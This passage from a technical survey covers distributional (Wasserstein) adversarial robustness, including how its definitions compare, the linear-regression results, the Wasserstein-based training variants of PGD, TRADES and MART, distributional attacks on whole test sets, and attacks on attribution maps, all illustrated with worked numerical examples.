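- **Transport map.** The adversary chooses a function that moves every input by at most $\varepsilon$, and the risk is the highest error rate that any such function can cause.
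- **Order-infinity ball.** The adversary replaces the distribution of each class with any other within $\varepsilon$ of it.

An example on a line shows the difference between the two expansions. If $A = (0, 1]$, the point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$, since $A$ has points arbitrarily close to 0. But 0 itself isn't in $A$, so no permitted move from $-\varepsilon$ reaches $A$. If half the inputs of class 0 were exactly at $-\varepsilon$, all of them would count as errors under the closed expansion and none would under the Minkowski expansion.

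Probability theory usually assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog point out that the Minkowski expansion of a Borel set need not be Borel, in which case the risk has no definite value. They fix this by extending the probabilities to a larger class of sets that always includes the expansion. They also show that in Euclidean space the Lebesgue measurable sets, to which the usual notion of volume applies, are sufficient.

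| Setting | Definitions that agree |
|---|---|
| Any complete, separable metric space, with $A$ Borel and probabilities extended as above | Minkowski expansion, transport map, order-infinity ball |
| Euclidean space, with $A$ Lebesgue measurable | Minkowski expansion, order-infinity ball |
| Euclidean space, with $A$ Lebesgue measurable and a density for each class | All four |

If the data distribution has a density, the closed expansion gives the same result as the Minkowski expansion, because the inputs on which they differ have zero volume and so zero probability. A finite training set has no density, but the definitions can differ there only if an example is exactly $\varepsilon$ from the region. These distinctions hardly matter in practice for the regions that ordinary networks produce, but Pydi and Jog report that neglecting them has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions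 in some theoretical papers.

The link to transport also gives the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve. Earlier work had shown that this risk is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_\varepsilon)$ for two equally frequent classes, where $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of mass that any coupling of the two classes pairs at a distance above $2\varepsilon$. If two inputs are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, an adversary can typically move both to the same point, where no classifier can tell them apart. Suppose class 0 is equally likely to be at 0 or 10, class 1 is equally likely to be at 3 or 20, and $\varepsilon = 2$. Only 0 and 3 are close enough to be moved to the same point, so $D_\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the lowest possible risk is 0.25. Pydi and Jog extended the formula to classes with unequal frequencies.

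### Linear regression

In linear regression, the whole family of orders can be compared exactly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, studied a model that predicts $\beta^\top x$ for an outcome $y$ and has the squared error as its loss. The adversary may move the inputs but not the outcomes. Let $a_i = |y_i - \beta^\top x_i|$ be the size of the error on example $i$, and let $\|\beta\|_*$ be the dual of the norm that measures the moves. For every order from 2 to infinity, they prove that the worst-case average loss is

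$$\max_{t_1, \dots, t_n \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(a_i + t_i \|\beta\|_*\big)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

This is adversarial training with a separate allowance $t_i$ for each example and a shared limit on all the allowances. At order infinity, the best choice is $t_i = \varepsilon$ for every example, which is the pointwise problem. At order 2, the allowances are proportional to the errors, and the maximum is

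$$\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i^2} + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Bigg)^2.$$

When the moves are bounded in the infinity norm, minimising this expression gives the square-root Lasso, an established method that minimises the root-mean-square error plus a multiple of $\|\beta\|_1$.

Suppose two examples have errors of 1 and 3, with $\|\beta\|_* = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Without perturbation, the mean squared error is 5. The pointwise adversary raises it to $(1.5^2 + 3.5^2)/2 = 7.25$. The order-2 adversary chooses allowances of 0.22 and 0.67, which raise it to $(\sqrt 5 + 0.5)^2 = 7.49$.

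Unlike the approximation of Staib and Jegelka, this formula needs no correction for splitting at any sample size. At order $p$, a move of length $t$ uses $t^p$ of the budget. For $p \ge 2$, the squared error is concave in the budget used, so splitting an example between a short move and a long one can't raise the error more than a single move in between. Splitting helped in the two-point classification example because the error there jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

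Below order 2 the worst-case loss is infinite for any nonzero $\beta$. At order 1, for example, the adversary can move a share $q$ of the mass by $\varepsilon/q$. As $q$ shrinks, that share's contribution to the average loss grows without limit, roughly as $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2/q$.

Stefansson and colleagues derived an upper bound on the average squared difference, over the training inputs, between the fitted predictions and those of the true coefficients. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in general, and as $1/n$ under further conditions on the data and the norm. These rates are the same for every order from 2 upwards, and at each of these orders the modeller can set the radius without knowing how noisy the outcomes are. Simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity matched the rates.

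The smallest radius at which the optimal coefficients are all zero varies with the order. For example, if the outcomes have absolute values of 1 and 3, this radius is about 12% larger for the pointwise method than for the square-root Lasso. When there are more coefficients than examples, a small enough radius gives an exact fit to the data. The largest radius that gives an exact fit is the same for every order above 2, and at order 2 it is at least as large and typically larger.

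In linear regression, then, the choice between the two adversaries seems to make only a modest difference, although the shared rates are upper bounds and Stefansson and colleagues note that the actual errors could still differ between orders. The result does not extend to deep networks, where the loss can change abruptly within the range of an attack.

### A price in place of a budget

The equality between a budget and a price, which comes from the dual formula, concerns two versions of one distributional problem. In the two-point example at order 2, the right price is $\gamma = 0.04$ for each unit of squared distance. Moving the near point then yields a net gain of $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ per unit of mass, and moving the far one yields $1 - 0.04 \times 25 = 0$. The dual value is

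$$0.04 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0.96 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.64,$$

which matches the budget calculation. It doesn't match the pointwise error of 0.50, and the theory gives no reason why it should.

Even with the right penalty, the two worst cases need only agree in value. At a penalty of 0.04, the adversary does equally well whatever share of the far point it moves. At a slightly lower penalty it moves everything, at an average transport cost of 13, and the error is 1. At a slightly higher penalty it moves only the near point, at an average transport cost of 0.5. No penalty forces the adversary to use exactly its budget of 4.

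The equivalence is more useful for training. The constrained problem amounts to minimising the dual expression over $\theta$ and $\gamma$ together. If the minimum is at $\theta^*$ and $\gamma^*$, then $\theta^*$ also minimises the penalised problem with the penalty coefficient fixed at $\gamma^*$, and any other minimiser of that penalised problem solves the constrained one. But $\gamma^*$ depends on the data, the model and the budget, and the modeller can find it only by solving the constrained problem.

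Staib and Jegelka kept the constraint partly because, as they note, no closed formula gives the penalty for a desired radius. Another reason was the infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel. A penalty on this norm usually has a gradient in only one pixel at a time, so a few steps of gradient ascent alter only a few pixels, although the true worst case alters all of them.

### A soft penalty and a hard ball

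Sinha and colleagues' penalty on squared distance produces a different adversary from the usual attack, even when the loss is linear, though it is often presented as a version of that attack. If the loss rises by $g$ per unit of distance and the penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the squared distance, the penalised adversary moves the point by $g/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 10$, points with slopes of 1 and 4 move by 0.1 and 0.4. A hard ball of radius 0.1 moves both by 0.1, which no single value of $\gamma$ can reproduce. If training halves the slopes, the penalised moves shrink to 0.05 and 0.2, while the hard-ball moves stay at 0.1.

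The penalised adversary also has a reason to avoid unnecessary movement. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this adversary's best transport map is cyclically monotone, which means that no exchange of destinations among the points would reduce the total squared distance. Suppose two points of the same class are at 0 and 1, and the loss has equal peaks at 2 and $-1$. A hard ball of radius 2 allows the adversary to send 0 to 2 and 1 to $-1$. Exchanging the destinations reduces the average squared distance from 4 to 1 but leaves the loss unchanged, so the hard-ball adversary gains nothing. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance, the penalised adversary gains an average of $3\lambda$ per point.

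Raising the penalty until the inner problem is concave doesn't make the two adversaries coincide, because the adversarial risk then approaches the ordinary risk. A steeper cost function comes closer to a hard ball constraint. Kim and Kwon suggest $(d(z, z')/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p > 1$. At half the radius, this cost is 0.25 for $p = 2$ and 0.001 for $p = 10$, while at one and a half times the radius it is 2.25 and 57.7. As $p$ grows, the cost tends to zero inside the ball and infinity outside it, but it is always 1 at distance $\varepsilon$.

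That boundary case can change the result. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely classes in the plane at $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with a radius of 1 in the 1-norm. Under the hard cost, the adversary can move all three to the origin, where a classifier can only guess, so the best possible risk is 2/3. If the third class starts even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the best possible risk drops to 1/3.

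The soft cost gives a different answer. With a penalty weight of 1, moving all three classes to the origin costs 1 but causes an error rate of only 2/3. Moving two of them together gives the adversary no net gain either. The adversary therefore doesn't move the data, and the best possible risk is 0 for every $p$. At a radius of 1.1, the cost of moving the classes to the origin tends to 0 as $p$ grows, and the risk tends to the hard-ball value of 2/3.

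Kim and Kwon chose the soft cost because jumps like the one from 2/3 to 1/3 rule out the statistical theory they wanted. They prove central limit theorems for the adversarial risk and bound a trained classifier's excess risk on new data, but the proofs assume a continuous, strictly convex cost. The results therefore don't apply to standard adversarial training, even though it is a distributional problem.

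## What training and testing against distributional adversaries has shown

Standard adversarial training is the order-infinity case of the distributional model, so any practical advantage of that model must come from a shared budget or a softer transport cost. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no distributional method that matched the best pointwise methods on deep networks. Testing was also indirect, because even researchers who trained against a distributional adversary then measured robustness with pointwise attacks, as Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*.

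### One objective for three training methods

Bui and colleagues started from three methods that each add a loss on the clean image $x$ to $\beta$ times a penalty on an altered copy $x'$.

| Method | Loss on the clean image | Penalty on the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs on $x'$ and $x$ |
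| MART | Cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the strongest wrong label | The same divergence, times the probability the network gives to wrong labels on $x$ |

The ordinary distributional problem can't express the TRADES or MART penalty, because its loss depends only on where a data point ends up and these penalties also need to know where it started. Bui and colleagues solved this by storing every example as a triple $(x, x, y)$. The adversary may move the first copy of the image at the usual transport cost, but changing the second copy or the label has infinite cost. If $g_\theta(x', x, y)$ is the total loss for one of the methods, duality gives

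$$\min_{\theta,\; \gamma \ge 0} \; \Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'} \big\{g_\theta(x', x, y) - \gamma c(x, x')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

With a suitable cost function, the distributional objective reduces to each of the pointwise methods. MART needs a small change to fit, because the original method chooses the altered image by cross-entropy rather than by the divergence.

To get something new, Bui and colleagues softened the edge of the ball. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the cost as

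$$c(x, x') = \begin{cases} d(x, x') & \text{if } d(x, x') < \varepsilon, \\ \varepsilon + \big(d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)/\tau & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a move of 8/255 has a cost of 8/255, and a move of 12/255 has a cost of 48/255. An image can therefore leave the ball if the extra loss outweighs the extra cost.

1. Start from a random point near the image and take a small step in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient.
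2. Step back towards the image by an amount proportional to $\gamma$ and the gradient of the cost.
3. Repeat both steps, usually ten times, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Raise $\gamma$ if the average cost over the batch exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise.
5. Update the network on the altered images.

Sinha and colleagues had to fix the penalty $\gamma$ in advance. Here, step 4 updates $\gamma$ during training by gradient descent on the dual expression, whose derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is the budget minus the average transport cost.

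### Small gains under pointwise attack

Bui and colleagues report that their versions are more robust than the originals in various settings. Liu and colleagues, who had no stake in Bui and colleagues' version of PGD training, later reran it as a baseline. They trained each network for 200 epochs with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the infinity norm, attacked it with 10-step PGD at the same radius, and averaged over three random seeds. In the table, "highest" is the best robust accuracy during training and "final" is the robust accuracy at the end.

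| Data set and network | Method | Clean | Highest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| | Distributional version | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 57.42% | 29.37% | 21.87% |
| | Distributional version | 56.20% | 29.35% | 22.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 86.51% | 55.64% | 48.81% |
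| | Distributional version | 85.99% | 55.82% | 49.01% |

At the best checkpoint, the distributional version gained 0.32, −0.02 and 0.18 percentage points. The 0.32-point gain is about the size of the spread between seeds. Clean accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Only the final CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 gained more than a point, and someone who stops training early would not use that network. Results under AutoAttack are similar, with 42.81% for the distributional version and 41.62% for PGD training on CIFAR-10.

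Liu and colleagues may not have tuned the method as carefully as its inventors did. Their test also differs from what the method trains for, since every attacked image stays inside a hard ball. But in this comparison the distributional adversary hardly improved generalisation to unseen adversarial examples, which is the usual argument for using it. Robust overfitting was almost as bad as before, and robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 7.3 points between the best checkpoint and the last.

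### Reweighting the adversarial examples

Liu and colleagues blame the overfitting on sampling error. Training against a Wasserstein adversary perturbs the training images but assumes they are a fair sample. To address this, Liu and colleagues use a two-stage ambiguity set. The adversary first moves the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ to some $Q'$ within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, and then replaces $Q'$ with any $Q$ for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q' \,\|\, Q)$ is at most $\kappa$.

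The reweighting adversaries that Hu and colleagues studied can't put probability on points outside the sample, because the divergence would then be infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence keeps it finite, so $Q$ can include images unlike any in the sample, as the true distribution does.

Liu and colleagues use this in a guarantee about new data. Let $\ell_\varepsilon$ be the pointwise worst loss, $D$ the diameter of the data space and $m$ the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover that space. With $\delta = (\sigma/(D+1))^p$, for any $\sigma > 0$,

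$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell_\varepsilon(\theta; z)] \le \mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon + \sigma,\, \kappa}(\theta, \hat P_n) \;\text{ for all } \theta\Big) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-\kappa n}\Big(\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)^{m},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon + \sigma,\, \kappa}$ is the worst-case training loss with a slightly enlarged Wasserstein radius. The bound doesn't require a Lipschitz loss, and it doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network.

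The difficulty is the number of balls, which Liu and colleagues argue needn't be excessive because real images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, roughly 26 for CIFAR-10. Suppose those images filled a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Covering it with infinity-norm balls of radius 0.1 would take $5^{26}$ of them, or about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$. With 50,000 training images and $\kappa = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the right side is positive only if $m$ is below about 1,360. So the theorem gives a reason to include sampling error in the ambiguity set, but it seems to guarantee nothing about CIFAR-10.

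The training algorithm is also simpler than the theory. It generates adversarial examples with Bui and colleagues' method and reweights them within each batch, without adding new images. If half the examples have a loss of 0.5 and half a loss of 1.5, $\kappa = 0.1$ lets the adversary give 71% of the weight to the higher-loss half, which raises the average loss from 1.00 to 1.21.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a 2023 method by Bennouna and colleagues, which in this setting amounts to reweighting ordinary pointwise adversarial examples. With the two methods above, this lets us examine the soft ball and the reweighting separately. The table gives the highest and final accuracy under 10-step PGD.

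| Adversarial examples | Reweighted | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | No | 52.91% / 45.16% | 29.37% / 21.87% | 55.64% / 48.81% |
| Distributional | No | 53.23% / 46.60% | 29.35% / 22.07% | 55.82% / 49.01% |
| Pointwise | Yes | 51.23% / 47.32% | 28.35% / 21.15% | 52.45% / 48.45% |
| Distributional | Yes | 51.95% / 48.58% | 28.95% / 23.09% | 53.87% / 51.26% |

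Among the reweighted networks, the distributional version does better in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. This is the most consistent evidence here for the distributional version, though the two reweighted methods may also differ in other details.

Reweighting gives mixed results. The combined method has the highest final accuracy in every column and reduces the fall from best to final to 3.4 points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. But its best checkpoint is less accurate than that of plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10, PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint reaches 52.91%, while the combined method run to the end reaches 48.58%. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020, when PGD with early stopping matched methods that had looked like improvements on it. Even if the checkpoint was chosen using the test set, the resulting bias can't account for a four-point gap.

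Clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 also fell, from 84.8% at $\kappa = 0$ to 80.4% at $\kappa = 0.2$, so a modeller can't simply raise $\kappa$ until the overfitting stops.

### Help from a second data set

For logistic regression, sampling error and attacks fit into one problem that a solver can handle exactly. Selvi and colleagues let the adversary shift the data distribution by up to $r$ in the Wasserstein distance of order 1, and then perturb each input by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst-case logistic loss under the perturbation is convex and Lipschitz in the input, so existing results for order 1 apply. With attacks in the infinity norm and no changes of label, the objective is

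$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big) + r\|w\|_1.$$

For the same classifier $w = (2, -1)$ and single input with a margin of 1.5, an attack of size 0.1 raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.263. A distributional radius of 0.05 adds $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$, for a total of 0.413. The penalty for the attack is applied inside the loss, while the penalty for sampling error is added to it.

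A ball large enough to contain the true distribution may be very conservative. Selvi and colleagues narrow the set of allowed distributions with auxiliary data, such as synthetic records or data from another region or period. If they know roughly how far the auxiliary source is from the true distribution, they can draw a second ball around the auxiliary sample and allow only distributions that lie in both balls. For example, suppose the original sample has a mean of 1.0 and its ball has a radius of 0.5, while the auxiliary sample has a mean of 1.8 and its ball has a radius of 0.6. The means of two distributions can't differ by more than their Wasserstein distance of order 1, so the first ball allows means from 0.5 to 1.5, the second allows 1.2 to 2.4, and a distribution in both must have a mean between 1.2 and 1.5.

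Selvi and colleagues prove that the problem with two balls is NP-hard for the logistic loss, even without attacks, so they solve a convex relaxation instead. They report that the relaxation outperforms benchmark methods on standard data sets. The method depends on estimating the distance between the true and auxiliary distributions, and in practice they choose the radii by cross-validation. It also relies on the convexity of the logistic loss, so it doesn't carry over to deep networks.

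### An attack on a whole test set

To test a network against a shared budget, an attacker has to decide how far to move each image. Bai and colleagues based their attack on a first-order approximation. For a small radius $\varepsilon$ at order $p$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, the worst-case average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)] + \varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\|\nabla_x \ell(\theta; z)\|_*^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

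At order infinity the second term is $\varepsilon$ times the average size of the gradient, and at order 2 it is $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square size. These are equal only if the loss is equally steep at every image. If the loss has slope 1 at one image in ten and is flat at the rest, the average is 0.1 and the root mean square is 0.32, so for small radii the order-2 adversary raises the loss about three times as much as the pointwise one. Two attacks with the same radius can therefore differ a lot in strength, and the difference depends on the network.

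The attack goes through the whole test set at once:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every image.
2. Move each image in its most harmful direction, by a distance proportional to the $(q-1)$-th power of its gradient's size.
3. If the test set as a whole has moved too far, project it back into the Wasserstein ball.
4. Repeat.

With order infinity and the infinity norm, all the distances are equal and the method becomes the fast gradient sign method or PGD.

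Cross-entropy tends to be steepest at images the network already misclassifies, so an attack with one budget shared across images would use most of it where it can cause no further errors. Bai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that is zero for every misclassified image. For a correctly classified image, the loss is minus the gap between the top two scores divided by the gap between the first and third. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give $-2/4 = -0.5$, and the loss rises to zero as the top two scores become equal. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, this loss produced a stronger distributional attack than the standard losses did.

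They also derived an estimate of accuracy under attack that is much faster to compute than AutoAttack. The estimate is accurate to first order, meaning its error becomes negligible relative to the radius as the radius shrinks. This does not prove that the estimate is accurate at a fixed radius such as 8/255.

### Choosing which images to move

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, showed that the true worst case is often much worse than this attack suggests. They used the fact, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright had established, that the error rate depends only on how far each image is from being misclassified. If image $i$ is at distance $d_i$ from the nearest error, the adversary chooses the share $s_i$ of its weight to move:

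$$\max_{0 \le s_i \le 1} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\, d_i^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

As in the earlier two-point example, the adversary moves the closest images first and continues until the budget runs out.

Nobody can compute $d_i$ exactly for a deep network, so Le and colleagues estimate it by search. For each of the strongest rival labels, they take up to 16 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ that raise the rival's score relative to the true label's. When the network makes an error, they halve the interval around the boundary eight times to find a closer error. A linear program then allocates the weight among the points found. Its solution splits at most one image's weight between two points, so almost all of the attack's gain comes from finding close errors and choosing which images to move.

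The table shows their results for one ResNet-18 on each data set, with distances in the infinity norm. Every figure after the clean accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Data set and radius | Clean | AutoAttack, pointwise | Bai and colleagues, order 2 | Le and colleagues, order 2 | Lowest found, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
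| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

On all 18 networks they tested, their search gave the lowest accuracy at order 2, averaging 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it took 4 minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack. However, the search as they write it out has no step to keep pixels between 0 and 1. If some of the altered inputs aren't valid images, the comparison favours their search.

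The order-2 adversary does this without very long moves. On CIFAR-10 it turned 59.4% of the images into errors, compared with 29.1% for the pointwise adversary. Since the average squared move over the whole test set was at most $(8/255)^2$, the root-mean-square move of the images it turned into errors was at most $8/\sqrt{0.594} = 10.4$ on the 255 scale. Unlike the pointwise adversary, it can transfer unused allowance from an image that needs a move of only 2 to one that needs a move of 9.

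For the same reason, a network can gain against one adversary and lose against the other. Suppose the radius is 8/255 and every image in a large test set is 9/255 from an error on network A. On network B, half the images are 7/255 from an error and the other half are 30/255 away.

| Network | Accuracy, pointwise | Accuracy, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 21% |
| B | 50% | 46% |

Network A is perfect in the pointwise test because every image would have to move slightly more than 8/255 to be misclassified. The order-2 adversary has a budget shared across images, so it can leave some unchanged and move $64/81 = 79\%$ of them. On B, it moves the closer half, and its remaining budget covers only another 4% of the total. Ranking the networks by pointwise accuracy at 8/255 would put A well ahead of B, although B is much more robust against a shared budget.

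### Lower loss with more errors

Training minimises a loss, while the results above count errors. Le and colleagues asked when a lower worst-case loss implies a lower worst-case error rate. They proved that the two rank classifiers in the same order for every data set and radius only if the loss takes one value for all correct predictions and a higher value for all wrong ones, apart from a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition because it also measures confidence. The logistic and hinge losses don't meet it either.

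Worst-case loss and worst-case accuracy can disagree almost completely. Suppose there are ten classes, all the data have the same label, and two classifiers each give the same output for every input, so that no attack can affect them. The first gives the true label a probability of 0.49 and one other label 0.51, so it is always wrong, with a loss of 0.71. The second gives the true label 0.2 and each of the others about 0.09, so it is always right, with a loss of 1.61. A method that minimises worst-case cross-entropy would pick the first. Le and colleagues prove that such pairs exist at every radius and every order, for cross-entropy and a broad class of other losses.

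These are constructed cases, and the theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like this. Le and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the ordinary test set and pointed to one that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy, at orders 1, 2 and infinity. They also produced reversals for all eight, but with single images chosen for the purpose. In ordinary use, the loss is probably a fair guide to large differences between networks. It is less reliable for differences of a point or less, such as those between PGD training and Bui and colleagues' version.

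### Training for a shared budget

The 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues proposed two ways of using the first-order approximation in training but tested neither. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) builds on the idea by extending TRADES to distributional threats. The method fine-tunes an already trained network, which avoids training a new one from scratch. In tests on a range of RobustBench networks, fine-tuning improved robustness to distributional attacks and kept pointwise robustness at its original level.

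This is more direct evidence than a pointwise test can give, because the network is tested against the kind of adversary used in its training. But the size of the measured gain depends on the attack used. On the three networks that Le and colleagues used to compare attacks in detail, accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower under their order-2 attack than under the attack of Bai and colleagues. A gain of a few points under a weaker attack could disappear under a stronger one, as happened with several defences against pointwise attacks.

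A larger budget also has a price in standard accuracy, which more data can't remove. The order-2 formula for linear regression shows this in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is $x$ plus noise, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts $\beta x$. The mean squared error is $1 + (1 - \beta)^2$, and ordinary training finds $\beta = 1$. Against an order-2 adversary with radius 0.6, the worst-case error is

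$$\Big(\sqrt{1 + (1 - \beta)^2} + 0.6\,|\beta|\Big)^2.$$

| Trained against | Slope $\beta$ | Standard error | Worst-case error, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Pointwise adversary, radius 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| Order-2 adversary, radius 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.96 |

These are population values, so they contain no sampling error. A steep slope predicts better on clean data but lets the adversary raise the error more with each unit of movement. At the same radius, training against the order-2 adversary raises the error on clean data about 1.5 times as much as pointwise training does, but lowers the worst-case error only from 1.98 to 1.96.

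## Attribution robustness in the uncertainty-set model

A pointwise adversary can perturb each input within its uncertainty set to change a network's attribution maps instead of raising its loss. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that such an adversary can change a map almost completely while the predicted label stays the same. In their example, a program reports a malignant tumour in a pathology image and highlights one region, where a doctor may then take a biopsy. An invisible change to the image could move the highlight elsewhere without changing the diagnosis, so testing the program's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

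### Attacks on the map

Let $I(x)$ be the attribution map of an input $x$, and let $D$ measure how much two maps differ. The attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and the same predicted label for } x \text{ and } x + \delta.$$

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. The first lowers the total score of the $k$ features that originally ranked highest. The second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third raises the total score inside a region that the attacker picks. The search resembles projected gradient descent and returns the image whose map changed most among those that kept the original label.

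An attribution map already contains gradients, so following the gradient of $D$ requires second derivatives. Rectified linear units are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched with softplus, a smooth approximation, in their place, then tested the altered images on the original network.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on 512 ImageNet images that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly. Even randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution scores in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks changed the attributions far more and hardly affected the network's confidence. In one case, the highest scores moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest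 of the three attribution methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network causes this, not the attribution method. The gradient map is accurate for both the original image and the altered one, but the gradients themselves differ. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ to the image alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's score. For a linear score, $H$ is zero, so the gradient map never changes. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction sharply over a short distance, and the direction that changes the map most may differ from the one that changes the prediction most.

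### Comparing two maps

Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that are still among the top $k$ after the attack. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and $k = 100$, two random rankings would share about 13% of their top $k$ features by chance.

Kendall's rank correlation compares the whole ranking. Take every pair of features and check whether the attack has reversed their order. With $n$ features, $n_c$ pairs in the same order and $n_d$ pairs in reverse order,

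$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for a complete reversal. Suppose four features have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 before an attack and 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 after it. Two of the six feature pairs have switched order, so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 = 0.33$. The top-2 intersection is 100%, while the top-1 intersection is 0%.

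Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on how far each feature moves in the ranking and equals 0.6 in this example. Later work on training mostly reports Kendall's rank correlation, which gives every pair of features equal weight. A reshuffle among thousands of unimportant background pixels can therefore lower it as much as a change in the part of the map that people look at. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing a whole map by ten doesn't change them.

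A weak attack makes a network's attributions look more robust than they are, just as it does with accuracy. In *FAR*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020) found that the top-$k$ intersection of an ordinary MNIST network changed considerably with the sharpness of the softplus curve used in the attack, and that at extreme settings the attack stopped finding good perturbations.

### Attributing the change in loss

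Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, turned the defence into a training problem. Their objective uses Integrated Gradients in an unusual way. Instead of measuring from a black image, it takes the nominal point $x$ as the baseline and attributes the change in the loss when the input moves to a perturbed point $x'$. Write this as $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')$. Along a straight line, its entry for feature $i$ is

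$$\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x \to x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell\big(\theta;\, x + \alpha(x' - x),\, y\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

A size function $s$ turns this vector into one number, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean data. The second, weighted by $\lambda \ge 0$, penalises the largest attribution that the pointwise adversary can produce. Unlike the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, this adversary may change the predicted label.

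Chen and colleagues define the objective for any path from $x$ to $x'$ and for any layer of the network. To attribute the change in loss to the units of a hidden layer, they integrate the gradient of the loss along the path that the layer's values take as the input moves. Completeness still holds, so the units' attributions add up to the total change in loss.

### Three special cases

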